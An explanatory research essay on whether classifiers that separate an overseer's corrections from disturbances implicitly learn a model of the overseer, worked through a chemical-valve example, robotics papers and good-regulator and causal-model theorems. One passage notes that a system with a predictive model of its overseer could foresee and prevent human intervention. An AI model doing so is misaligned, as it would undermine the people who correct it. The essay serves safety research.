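# Whether classifiers that recognise human corrections contain a hidden model of the overseer

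## Corrections, disturbances and the classifier that separates them

A machine that acts in the physical world has to keep working when outside forces push on it, such as wind on a drone or a pressure surge in a valve. Control engineers call these inputs disturbances, and keeping a machine on task despite them is called disturbance rejection. But sometimes the push comes from a person who takes hold of the machine because it is doing the wrong thing. The people entitled to correct, redirect or stop a system are its overseer, and a correction is an outside input the overseer uses to deliberately change what the system does. A machine that cancels every push also cancels corrections, but it can't give way to every push either, because disturbances would then keep it from doing its task.

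One way to separate corrections from disturbances is to record many pushes, have people label them, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. This network is called a correction classifier. Its inputs are forces and timings, but the labels depend on a person's purpose and standing. The network may learn to predict them from a physical feature that corrections happen to share. Or it may develop an internal model of the overseer, which nobody trained it to produce and which might not be apparent from its output. Few people have tested directly which of these happens, so most of the evidence comes from related work on robots, small networks and language models.

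### Cancelling a push

A controller can detect an outside force without a sensor at the point of contact. It uses readings of the body's motion, a record of the motors' effort, and a model of the body's mass to predict how the body should move. If the body moves differently, something outside must have acted on it, and the size of the difference gives the size of the force. A classical controller then adds an equal and opposite effort.

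Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, applied the idea to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motor-driven joints. They start from the standard equation of motion:

M(q)v̇ + C(q, v)v + g(q) = τₘ + τₑ

Here q is the robot's posture and v its velocity. The left side adds up inertia, velocity-dependent forces and gravity. On the right, τₘ is what the motors contribute, and τₑ is the disturbance, which covers everything else. Solving for τₑ directly would need the acceleration v̇, which is hard to measure cleanly, so the estimator works with momentum, p = M(q)v. It keeps a running total of the momentum that the motors, the known dynamics and its own latest estimate of τₑ should have produced. It then subtracts this total from the robot's actual momentum and multiplies the difference by a fixed gain to get the new estimate. With the gain that Lyu and colleagues used on the hardware,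 the estimate closes about 63% of the gap to a steady push in a third of a second. A smoothing filter adds a little more delay, so short, sharp knocks show up late and blurred in the estimate.

A classical controller would subtract the estimate, but ADAPT passes it to a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into target joint positions. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to follow a commanded velocity while simulated forces of up to 40 newtons acted on the robot. In simulation at 60 newtons, it still held its speed and heading better than an otherwise identical policy without the estimate. Lyu and colleagues then commanded the real robot to stand still while an operator applied force to its torso and shoulder, and the robot shifted its whole posture to resist.

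The estimate would have been the same if the operator had wanted the robot to step aside. τₑ combines the effects of human contact with those of payloads, reactions from the surroundings, joint friction and errors in the mass model. In another test, the experimenters attached a 4-kilogram weight to one of the robot's hands, and the robot tilted its torso the other way to compensate. A person pulling that hand down with a force of about 40 newtons would produce nearly the same reading, and presumably the same tilt.

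*CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the same model of robot to yield to pushes, whereas ADAPT trains it to resist them. During CompliantBot's training, a virtual spring pulls on some part of the body. While it pulls, the reward for keeping to the task shrinks and a reward for lowering the force takes its place. When the spring releases, the original reward returns. The policy receives only its commands and a short history of its own motion, with no force reading. In two snapshots from simulated walking, a spring at the right wrist pulled with 5.17 newtons on a robot running an ordinary policy and 1.37 newtons on one running the yielding policy. In both ADAPT and CompliantBot, the designers chose one response to every push in advance, so neither robot treats a push from its overseer differently from one caused by the wind or a stranger.

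CompliantBot also doesn't take corrections, because it yields only while it is being pulled and then returns to its original task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) objected to this behaviour in robot arms in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. If an arm carries a mug at an angle that will spill the coffee, a person has to straighten it repeatedly, because the arm returns to its old plan whenever they let go. Their robot instead treats a push as evidence about what the person wants. The designers choose in advance which features of the task can matter, such as how upright the mug is, and the robot learns from pushes during the task how much weight the person gives to each. A correction classifier only decides which pushes should be treated as evidence in this way.

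### Sorting pushes at a valve

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a controller uses a motor to hold a valve at a set opening, and a lever lets a person move the valve by hand. Sensors report the force on the lever, its position and speed, and the motor's torque. Of every 1,000 pushes on the lever, 200 are corrections by the operator on shift, who wants to change the flow. The other 800 come from pressure surges, vibration, passing trolleys and, occasionally, a contractor who wants the lever out of the way. The controller should yield to the corrections and resist the other pushes.

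Classifiers usually work from readings of this kind. The plan for the University of Waterloo's *Classification of Physical Human-Robot Interaction from Joint Sensor Feedback* is to use joint position, speed and torque, plus quantities computed from them such as joint power. The cases to distinguish include an accidental bump, a helpful adjustment and a shove that gets the robot out of danger. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes a scheme in which a robot first detects contact, may then classify it as intentional or unintentional, and tries to determine what the person wants only if the contact is intentional.

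Someone has to label the training data. At the plant, an engineer might go through the recorded pushes with the shift log and camera footage, and write "correction" wherever the operator on duty moved the lever on purpose to change the flow. That rule refers to a person and a purpose, neither of which appears in the force readings. Rules that are easier to apply label something else. *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals for Measuring Cross-Dataset Cue Transfer in Human-Robot Interaction Anticipation* (2026), a study of predicting when people will interact with a robot, uses physical contacts with the platform as labels, and notes that its models therefore predict an event and not an intention. Similarly, if the engineer marked every push longer than half a second as a correction, the classifier would learn to detect duration, even if its output were called "correction".

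If the classifier mistakes a correction for a disturbance, the motor works against the operator while a tank overfills. The opposite mistake lets a pressure surge reset the valve. Assistive robots make similar mistakes. The touch classifier in *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) sorts the pressure of a user's palm into five intents. Because the palm never leaves the sensor, even a "stop" or turning gesture often carries some forward pressure. The classifier too readily outputs "speed up" as a result, so the robot may accelerate when the user asks it to stop.

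Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier separates corrections from disturbances. A classifier that labels every push at the valve a disturbance is right 80% of the time, but it overrides every correction the operator makes. A better measure also weighs the harm each kind of error does. Let Cₘ be the harm from missing a correction and Cᶠ the harm from yielding to a disturbance. Yielding is the better choice whenever the probability that the push is a correction exceeds Cᶠ/(Cᶠ + Cₘ). This threshold is one half if the two errors are equally harmful, and one tenth if missing a correction is nine times as bad. One tenth is below the 20% base rate of corrections, so in that case a controller with no other evidence would do best to yield to every push. With better evidence about each push, it could yield to some and resist others.

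### Deliberate and entitled

By definition, a correction is a push that is deliberate (intent) and comes from someone entitled to make it (authority).

Car regulation already handles both corrections and disturbances, with rules that people wrote by hand. Regulation No. 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous steering by the driver. It requires the system to aim to recover its motion after disturbances, but a turn of the steering wheel must override the system once it passes a threshold of force and duration. The threshold varies with the driver's attentiveness, which the car checks from the direction of the gaze or the movement of the head. These criteria help indicate whether the driver intends to take control. The car also checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and otherwise asks the driver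 to take over. This check can serve as a proxy for authority, since the person in that seat is the one entitled to drive.

A passenger who reaches across and pulls hard on the wheel acts deliberately but has no right to do so. If the driver is seated, belted and watching the road, the pull could still pass every one of those checks.

Roboticists write far more about intent than about whether a person is entitled to correct the robot, and by intent they often mean more than whether a push was deliberate. The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) defines intent as the underlying variables that help to explain and predict a partner's future movements and forces, from a desired trajectory up to plans and preferences. This definition hardly covers entitlement, except perhaps where the survey includes the roles of leader and follower. The omission matters little when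 one person and one robot carry a table, but it matters a good deal at a plant with contractors on site. Even for intent alone, the survey lists separating what a person wants from environmental disturbances as a practical problem in force sensing.

### Three grades of information about people

The weakest thing a correction classifier could pick up is a source cue, an observable mark of where an input came from, such as its channel, duration or signature. At the valve, the operator's pushes might build slowly and last two seconds, while surges spike and vanish. An internal value that tracks duration would then sort most pushes correctly without any information about operators. Some current robots already respond to source cues. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained humanoid that follows a pull once it exceeds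 15 newtons and uses anything weaker to steady itself. Sometimes designers supply the cue directly. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a walking policy that receives a flag marking when its arms are under outside control during training. Even a good cue can leave out information about the person behind it. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, states that monitoring picks up physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

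A person variable, the middle grade, is an internal value that tracks the intent or authority of whoever produced the input. In the valve classifier, it would be high when the operator means to move the valve, whether by a slow lean or by a sharp slap in an emergency, and low when a contractor leans on the lever for just as long. The value depends only on the readings, so if the two leans produce identical force traces, no network that receives only those traces can tell them apart.

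The strongest grade is a predictive overseer model, which is internal structure that can predict what the overseer will do in varied circumstances. In the valve example, this structure would predict that the operator will close the valve when the tank passes its upper mark, push harder if the first push meets resistance, and leave the lever alone during the shift handover, even though the engineer included none of this in the labels.

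A system could use a predictive model of its overseer to work out when the overseer will step in and how to prevent it. A source cue gives the system very little with which to anticipate or manipulate people. One argument for building AI without human models is that a system ignorant of people is less able to deceive them. This argument is a reason to avoid predictive overseer models, but it is compatible with using source cues.

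### Inside the network

All three grades are claims about what happens between a network's input and its output. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with weights set by training, and applies a fixed function to it. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. Fifty times a second, ADAPT's policy converts sensor readings, given as 554 numbers, into joint targets. Its three hidden layers have 512, 256 and 128 units, so each pass produces 896 activations between input and output. The training reward depends on how the robot moves and the forces it meets, and nobody assigns meanings to these activations.

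A feature is a property of the input that a neural network's activations track. A single unit may rise and fall with the property, or a weighted sum of many units may. A humanoid's policy could well contain a feature for the load on its right hand even if nobody planned one. Researchers commonly look for features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations.

In the valve classifier, a source cue or a person variable could be a single feature. A predictive overseer model would need features for the tank level, the time of day and the operator's habits, and weights that combine them into a forecast. Two classifiers can agree on all 1,000 labelled pushes even if one tracks how long a push lasts and the other tracks whether the operator meant it, so comparing their outputs with the labels will not show which one tracks intent.

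## What the labels alone require a classifier to represent

Training rewards a classifier for matching its labels. If physical cues are enough to match them, the labels don't require it to represent the person who pushed. In the valve example, how much the classifier must represent about purpose and entitlement depends on what else the corrections have in common.

### Long pushes and signed pushes

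Suppose that 90% of corrections at the valve last longer than half a second, and only 10% of disturbances do. The 1,000 pushes then divide as follows:

| | Corrections | Disturbances | Probability of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pushes | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| Short pushes | 20 | 720 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Before the classifier measures anything, the odds that a push is a correction are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Corrections are nine times as likely as disturbances to be long, so a long push raises the odds to 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. A short push lowers the odds to 1 to 36.

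A controller that yields only to long pushes misses 20 corrections and yields to 80 disturbances, so it errs on 10% of pushes. Resisting every push would err on 20%. The same rule is still best if missing a correction is nine times as bad as yielding to a disturbance, because the probability that a push is a correction is above the one-tenth threshold for long pushes and below it for short ones. Yielding to short pushes as well would be better only if missing a correction were more than 36 times as bad.

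No network can get below 10% error from duration alone, whatever it represents internally. To do better, it must use another difference between corrections and disturbances of the same length, such as how the force builds up. A person variable might combine several such differences into one estimate of intent, but training rewards that only to the extent that simpler cues leave errors.

Engineers can remove most of those errors with hardware. Suppose each operator carries a badge containing a secret key and holds the badge to the lever when making a correction. The badge produces a digital signature, a number computed from the secret key and a short message such as the time of the push. The controller stores a matching public key, which it can use to check that the signature came from the secret key and that the message hasn't changed since. If every correction carries a valid signature and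 no disturbance does, a controller that yields exactly when the signature is valid makes no errors. It needs only one internal value, a source cue for whether the signature is valid, and can ignore duration. A person variable can't improve its accuracy, because there are no errors left to remove.

Occasional failures in the channel don't change this much. If operators forget their badges for 10 of the 200 corrections, about nine of those pushes will be long, and so will 80 of the disturbances. A long unsigned push is then a correction with probability 9/89, or about 0.10. If the two errors are equally harmful, the controller should still resist every unsigned push, and it will be wrong 1% of the time.

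A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not who used it. A thief with the operator's badge produces a valid signature, and so does an operator acting under threat. An operator who has misread a gauge also signs normally. Their action still counts as a correction, but the signature can't show that it is a bad idea.

An emergency stop button verifies even less, because it works the same way whether it is pressed by a palm, an elbow or the corner of a trolley. Plant operators accept this partly because anyone on site is usually allowed to stop a machine, so there is no authority to check. An unnecessary stop also tends to do much less harm than a missed one, so it makes sense to stop the machine on slight evidence.

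A classifier could in principle learn to recognise stolen badges, but only if the training data contain some. Suppose thieves make two of the 202 signed pushes and the engineer labels both as disturbances. The signature rule then errs on 0.2% of all pushes. A network could remove those errors by learning how thieves handle a lever or, probably more easily, by memorising the two examples. If the data contain no thefts, the labels don't favour either solution. Hardware can also make coercion a source cue. For example, some alarm systems accept a duress code, a second PIN that opens the door as usual but silently reports a threat.

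### One remembered bit

In all these cases the controller can work out the right label from the push alone. Now suppose the plant replaces the badges with a chip in the lever's housing that signs every push by a human hand, no matter whose. Anyone who enters the room first logs in at a keypad. On Monday the operator logs in at 9:00 and leans on the lever at 9:20. On Tuesday a contractor does the same, with the same force and for just as long. The controller receives two identical signed pushes, but the engineer labels the first a correction and the second a disturbance.

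A controller whose only input is the current push has to treat the operator's push and the contractor's alike. If it yields with probability q, it errs on the operator's push with probability 1 − q and on the contractor's with probability q. These add up to 1 for any q, so if the two cases are equally common, the controller is wrong half the time. To do better, it has to store information from the login until the push. One bit is enough if it switches on when the operator logs in and off when a contractor does.

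Here the labels do require the system to represent information about authority. Within the training data, the bit is on when the person pushing is entitled to push and off when they aren't, so it meets the definition of a person variable. But it also records which code someone last typed. If the operator logs in and a contractor pushes the lever while the operator is away, the bit stays on, whereas a variable that tracked whether the person pushing was entitled to push would switch off. Until the training data include a push like that, the labels fit both kinds of bit equally well.

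### The good regulator theorem

An old result in cybernetics appears to require far more than one bit. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, presented a theorem that they took to show that any successful regulator must model what it regulates. They inferred from it that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment. If the title were literally true, a controller that handled the operator's pushes well would have to be a model of whatever produces them, including the operator.

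In their proof, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it lowers H(Z), the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

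The first step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator's responses to any given state must all lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator's responses to some state s sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂. It could instead always respond to s with the one whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. With two outcomes, for example, moving from a 60/40 split to 70/30 lowers entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. In the second step, Conant and Ashby keep one of the optimal regulator's responses to each state and drop the rest, which leaves a regulator with one fixed response per state and doesn't change the outcomes.

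The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". They concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model, but describe those that aren't as unnecessarily complex. In the proof, the unnecessary complexity is randomness that doesn't affect the outcome.

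Let Z be how far the valve is open. A controller that resists every push keeps Z constant, so H(Z) is zero, and "always resist" is a fixed function of the state. This controller is therefore an optimal regulator and a model in the 1970 sense, although it overrides all 200 corrections. The proof also lets the regulator respond to S directly. For a correction classifier, S would include whether the push is a correction, which the classifier is supposed to determine.

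Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, criticises the theorem for this assumption of perfect knowledge and for counting a regulator that simply copies its input as a model. Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator an observation X in place of S and has it maximise expected utility. An optimal regulator with no needless variation then responds the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for S. In the Bayes calculation at the valve, for example, all long pushes imply the same probability of a correction, 0.69, so the controller treats them alike.

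This still doesn't require the controller to calculate 0.69, since a timer set to half a second produces the same behaviour. Wentworth claims only that the regulator is equivalent to one that works out the probabilities first. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the repair to entropy and adds that none of these versions determines a regulator's internal structure, except that it must be consistent with the behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar caveat about Richens and Everitt's theorem on agents that cope with changed conditions.

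Wentworth's second repair constrains the regulator's internals by delaying its decision. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and loses access to X. A second input, Y, then determines which decision the regulator faces. Suppose that for any two observations with different implications for S, some Y calls for different actions. An optimal regulator must then have stored different summaries for them, because M is all it has left of X. M therefore contains the full probability distribution over S. If the regulator also stores as little as it can, M contains nothing else.

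How much M has to hold depends on how varied the later decisions are. Suppose the controller can infer from the login how likely the next push is to be a correction: 0.95 for the shift operator, 0.69 for a trainee and 0.05 for a contractor. If the two errors are always equally harmful, the controller should yield to the operator and the trainee and resist the contractor, so M needs only one bit. But suppose that on some days the tank is nearly full, and wrongly yielding is four times as bad as wrongly resisting. The threshold on those days is 0.8, so the controller should still yield to the operator but resist the trainee. To support the right decision on both kinds of day, M must distinguish all three logins. If the threshold could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, M would need to preserve the exact probability.

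Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even perfect yes-or-no bets on future observations don't generally determine the probabilities behind them, because quite different probabilities can lead to the same bets. But we can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices if it has to choose between each bet and lotteries with many different odds. Nayebi's theorems also cover agents that randomise and make some mistakes, so they apply better to trained networks than the older results do.

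In the tank example, though, even the exact probability is a single number about the next push. Under Wentworth's theorem, a controller would have to store the operator's habits only if S included those habits and some later decision depended on them.

### Doorstops and detectives

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) still applied the theorem to every good regulator, but changed what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the successful combinations contain a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it, which Virgo and colleagues call a regulating set.

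The regulating set provides the model. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x in the regulating set. The agent then acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state, which comes with a new belief. Because the agent and environment states never leave the regulating set as a pair, the new belief always includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave open. It may be vaguer than necessary, but it never rules out the true state. Virgo and colleagues prove, without any assumption about simplicity or perfect knowledge, that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply success.

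The theorem applies even to a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, the observer attributes to it one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A clutch that lets the valve's lever slip above a fixed force also has one state, so its model is as trivial as the doorstop's, whatever it manages to regulate. The controller with the login bit has two states, so an observer can interpret it as believing that the operator logged in last or as believing that a contractor did. This belief changes only when someone uses the keypad, so the controller is only slightly closer to the detective than the doorstop is.

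Because every good regulator has a model in this sense, the theorem can't be used to distinguish a controller with a hidden model of its operator from one without. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues similarly that the earlier results define an internal model so permissively that the definition includes systems that don't use one. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial, and also hold that a model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. They suggest that a detective's model differs from a doorstop's trivial one in how closely the agent's states are intertwined with those of its environment, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

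In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) counts a regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest possible description of the world shorter, and measures the model's size by the number of bits saved. Ruffini compares the outcome's complexity with and without the regulator, and proves that the more the regulator reduces it, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. But a count of shared bits doesn't show what the bits are about. The controller that checks badges stores a public key, typically hundreds of bits long, and a full description of the plant would include the same key. The controller therefore shares hundreds of bits with its world, but none of them help to predict what the operator will do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) also measures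 shared information, and finds that a policy optimal for a single reward need carry only part of the information about its environment.

The internal model principle of control theory is a much stricter result that applies directly to disturbance rejection. Under this principle, a linear controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly, and keeps doing so when the machine's properties vary a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady vibration, for instance, it needs an internal oscillator at the same frequency. A valve controller of this kind would contain a small model of the pump that shakes the pipe. It wouldn't need a model of the operator, because it gives way to the operator's pushes and doesn't cancel them. The principle also covers controllers that follow a moving target without error, so it might become relevant to people if the valve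 had to track the operator's hand exactly. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that, for systems that run without outside input, an internal model in this strict sense can always be interpreted in terms of beliefs.

### Separate memories for hidden conditions

The login example is a special case of a theorem with a numerical bound from *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). The theorem concerns an agent that may be in either of two hidden conditions and cannot tell which from its current observation, so it has to rely on memory. In both conditions, every sufficiently good policy is likely to pass through the same observed state, where the two conditions require incompatible actions. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them.

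The bound on this difference uses total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Yamin and colleagues prove that

TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g) in each condition.

Here ε is the optimality error, the most value the agent can lose relative to the best policy for the condition it is in. The reach probability ρ is the minimum chance that a near-optimal policy reaches the shared state. Later rewards count for less, and γᵗ is the discount at the time t when the agent reaches that state. The value gap g is how much worse any wrong action is than any right one. If the right-hand side is negative, the theorem gives no guarantee.

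If the optimality error is 0.01, the reach probability is 1, the discount factor at the shared state is 0.9 and the value gap is 0.2, then η is 0.01/(1 × 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.056, in each condition. The distance is then at least 0.89. If the two conditions are equally likely, someone who could read the agent's memory at that moment could identify the condition correctly at least 94% of the time.

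The proof is short. Each wrong action at the shared state adds at least γᵗg to the agent's loss, and the agent reaches that state with probability at least ρ. Its total loss is at most ε, so once there it can choose wrongly with probability at most η. It therefore picks the first condition's right actions with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first condition and at most η₂ in the second. The agent applies the same decision rule to its memory in both conditions, so its memory must differ between them by at least as much as its behaviour does.

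The guarantee weakens quickly when the shared state is rare. If the agent reaches it in one run in ten and the other numbers stay the same, η rises to 0.56 in each condition and the bound falls to zero. An agent with the same small error could then ignore the hidden condition. Nayebi also gives a version of the guarantee for average performance, in which the loss depends directly on how often the distinction matters. Suppose that two histories call for opposite bets, each right 95% of the time, and that an agent's memory merges them. The agent then loses at least 47% of the achievable score on those bets. If they make up 1% of all its bets, the overall loss could be under half a percent. Stolen badges at the valve would be rarer still, so a classifier could fit the labels almost as well without a memory that distinguishes those cases.

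Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in ForkWorld, a small simulated grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent can see whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In one hidden condition its "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. After 5,000 training episodes, agents without memory reached the goal 19% of the time. Picking an arm at random would have given 50%, but contradictory training signals at the fork caused these agents to hesitate there or turn back. Agents that could see their last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, succeeded 75% to 78% of the time. Memoryless agents that received the hidden condition as an input always succeeded. Recurrent agents with the same input reached only 78%, so having to infer the condition probably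 wasn't what limited their performance.

The researchers also trained linear probes to read the hidden condition from the agents' activations at the fork. When an agent first arrived, the probes did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the condition. After the agent had tried an arm and returned, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for agents without. The valve controller's task is easier because the keypad identifies who has logged in before any push arrives.

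Memory can separate two conditions without modelling what lies behind them. Any difference in memory satisfies the theorem, including a single switch that the keypad flips. Yamin and colleagues stress that separation alone doesn't make the environment's dynamics recoverable from memory. For that they need a second theorem, with the stronger premise that the memory is good enough to estimate the agent's prospects on a set of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next step. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one recurrent agent's memory cut the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%. It mostly recovered which way "up" leads.

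A model that predicts the overseer's behaviour would have to represent far more than the login bit. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the tank is past its upper mark, combine into 1,024 situations. The login bit distinguishes the operator from the contractor but doesn't predict what the operator will do in any of these situations. These theorems would show that the controller must store such predictions only if differences in the operator's likely behaviour changed the right response to some push often enough to affect the controller's performance.

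All these results set a minimum on what a system represents. Even a modest network like ADAPT's policy can represent much more than one bit, and no theorem here prevents training from making it do so. The labels may also contain more information about people than the engineer intended. An engineer who labels pushes from camera footage can see what the operator did after each one, and may label an ambiguous push a correction because the operator then nodded and walked away, or a disturbance because the operator rushed to put the lever back. The classifier has only the readings up to the push, so to match those labels it would have to predict what the operator was about to do.

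## What coping with new situations adds to the requirement

All 1,000 pushes at the valve date from one crew of operators, who held the lever for more than half a second in 90% of their corrections. Suppose a new crew takes over and prefers quick taps, so that only 30% of corrections are long, while disturbances stay as they were. Researchers call a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use a distribution shift. After this one, the pushes divide as follows:

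| | Corrections | Disturbances | Probability of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pushes | 60 | 80 | 0.43 |
| Short pushes | 140 | 720 | 0.16 |

The old rule, which yields only to long pushes, now misses 140 corrections and yields to 80 disturbances, so it errs on 22% of pushes, compared with 20% for a controller that never yields. The classifier halved the errors under the old crew, but the plant would do slightly better without it under the new one.

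Let s be the share of corrections that are long. Of every 1,000 pushes, 200 × s are long corrections and 80 are long disturbances. If resisting a correction is as harmful as yielding to a disturbance, the controller should yield to a long push when s is above 40% and resist it when s is below 40%.

Now suppose an investigator has no records of disturbances, but can give the controller any value of s and see how it would respond to a long push. If the controller always responds in the best way, its response flips when s is 40%, the point where long corrections and long disturbances are equally common. The investigator knows that corrections make up 20% of pushes, so long corrections at that point are 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all pushes. Long disturbances must also be 8% of all pushes, which is one in ten disturbances. The investigator has worked out how often surges and trolleys produce long pushes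 without observing any disturbances. The same method works on any controller that does well at every value of s, because a controller with the wrong flip point would make avoidable errors at some values.

### From flip points to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this kind of inference into a general theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They define a causal model as a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. In the valve example, one arrow would run from whether a push is a correction to how long the push lasts.

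Records of past pushes can't show which way that arrow points, because the same frequencies would result if duration somehow determined what counted as a correction. An intervention, which is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, can show the direction. Suppose someone fits a damper that makes every push long. If the arrow runs from correction to duration, 20% of pushes will still be corrections, but if it runs the other way, the figure will be 69%, because 69% of the old crew's long pushes were corrections.

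The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. The rule might set the variable to one value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies several local interventions, each with a given probability. A policy's regret is how much less expected utility it gets than the best policy for the same conditions. If each error at the valve loses one point, the old rule has no regret under the old crew, compared with other rules based on duration. Under the new crew, its regret is 0.02 points per push.

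Richens and Everitt's first theorem concerns an agent with an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on its environment. In almost all decision tasks, these policies determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility directly or indirectly, including those the agent can't observe. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. Their second theorem allows some regret. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, as long as it is small, and the recovered graph may lack weak causal links. They present the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

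Both theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on. Classification meets this condition because labelling a push as a disturbance doesn't change whether it was one. Richens and Everitt's first diagram shows a classifier that predicts a label from features that the label causes.

The proof relies on finding flip points, where the controller's best choice changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, work through a small case with abstract variables, whose numbers can be applied to the valve. Suppose the controller must choose whether to yield before it senses anything about the push, and earns one point if it chooses correctly. When the tank is nearly full, 70% of pushes are corrections, but the investigator doesn't know this. The investigator tells the controller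 that, with probability q, the tank is nearly full and people push as they normally would, and that otherwise a machine produces a disturbance. The probability of a correction is then 0.7q, so the best choice flips from resisting to yielding as q rises past 5/7, where 0.7q equals one half. The investigator finds this flip point and divides one half by 5/7 to recover the 70%.

The investigator can then repeat the procedure with the tank nearly empty. If only 10% of pushes are then corrections, the controller resists at every value of q, which already shows that the tank level affects whether operators step in. To recover the 10%, the investigator replaces the machine's disturbance in the mixture with a guaranteed correction. The probability of a correction is then 0.1q + (1 − q), and the best choice flips from yielding to resisting as q passes 5/9. The general proof works backwards in the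 same way, from the utility to its direct causes and then to their causes.

This result implies that a controller that coped with enough changes of this kind would have to encode much more than the login bit. The recovered facts describe what operators do in different circumstances, so they form part of a predictive model of the overseer.

### How many changes the controller must survive

The theorem requires a great deal of robustness. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, fix it at yes or fix it at no. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and the agent must also do well under mixtures of them in any proportion. Some could not realistically happen at a plant, such as reversing whether each operator wants to change the flow while everything else stays the same. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes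 would still reveal part of the causal model. For example, a valve controller that copes with every value of s, but with no other change, reveals one number.

That number describes disturbances. The recovered model includes intent only if intent affects the utility and the agent copes with changes to it. In a model with two variables, "correction" and "duration", the yes-or-no variable "correction" stands for both intent and authority. To force a controller to separate them, the set of shifts would have to change them independently. For example, contractors might start adjusting the flow deliberately, or operators might start bumping the lever by accident.

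Engineers can also remove the pressure by how they define a correction. The theorem applies only if no single policy is best under all distributions. If a correction is any push with a valid signature, and the controller can check signatures, then yielding to signed pushes is best under every crew and every style of pushing. In that case, the theorem does not imply that the controller has a causal model. The drawback of this definition is that a push signed with a badge counts as a correction even when a thief is using the badge.

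The agent in the theorem also receives a description of each intervention as an input. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes with sensors that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt answer that a description only makes the task easier. An agent that copes without a description could ignore one if given it, so it must know at least as much as the agent in the theorem.

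This reply holds for agents that do cope. A controller that senses only the current push can't cope, because a long push from the new crew looks exactly like one from the old crew. It would need a memory, such as a tally of past pushes. Long pushes fell from 26% of all pushes under the old crew to 14% under the new one, so a tally over a few hundred pushes would reveal the change.

Nayebi's result on memories that merge two conditions applies here too. If the controller's memory doesn't distinguish the two crews, its best option is to keep yielding to long pushes. Under the new crew, yielding is right 43% of the time and resisting 57%, so the controller loses a quarter of the achievable score on those pushes. Averaged equally over the two crews, the loss is an eighth. The tally is enough to avoid this loss, and it contains no information about who pushes the lever or why.

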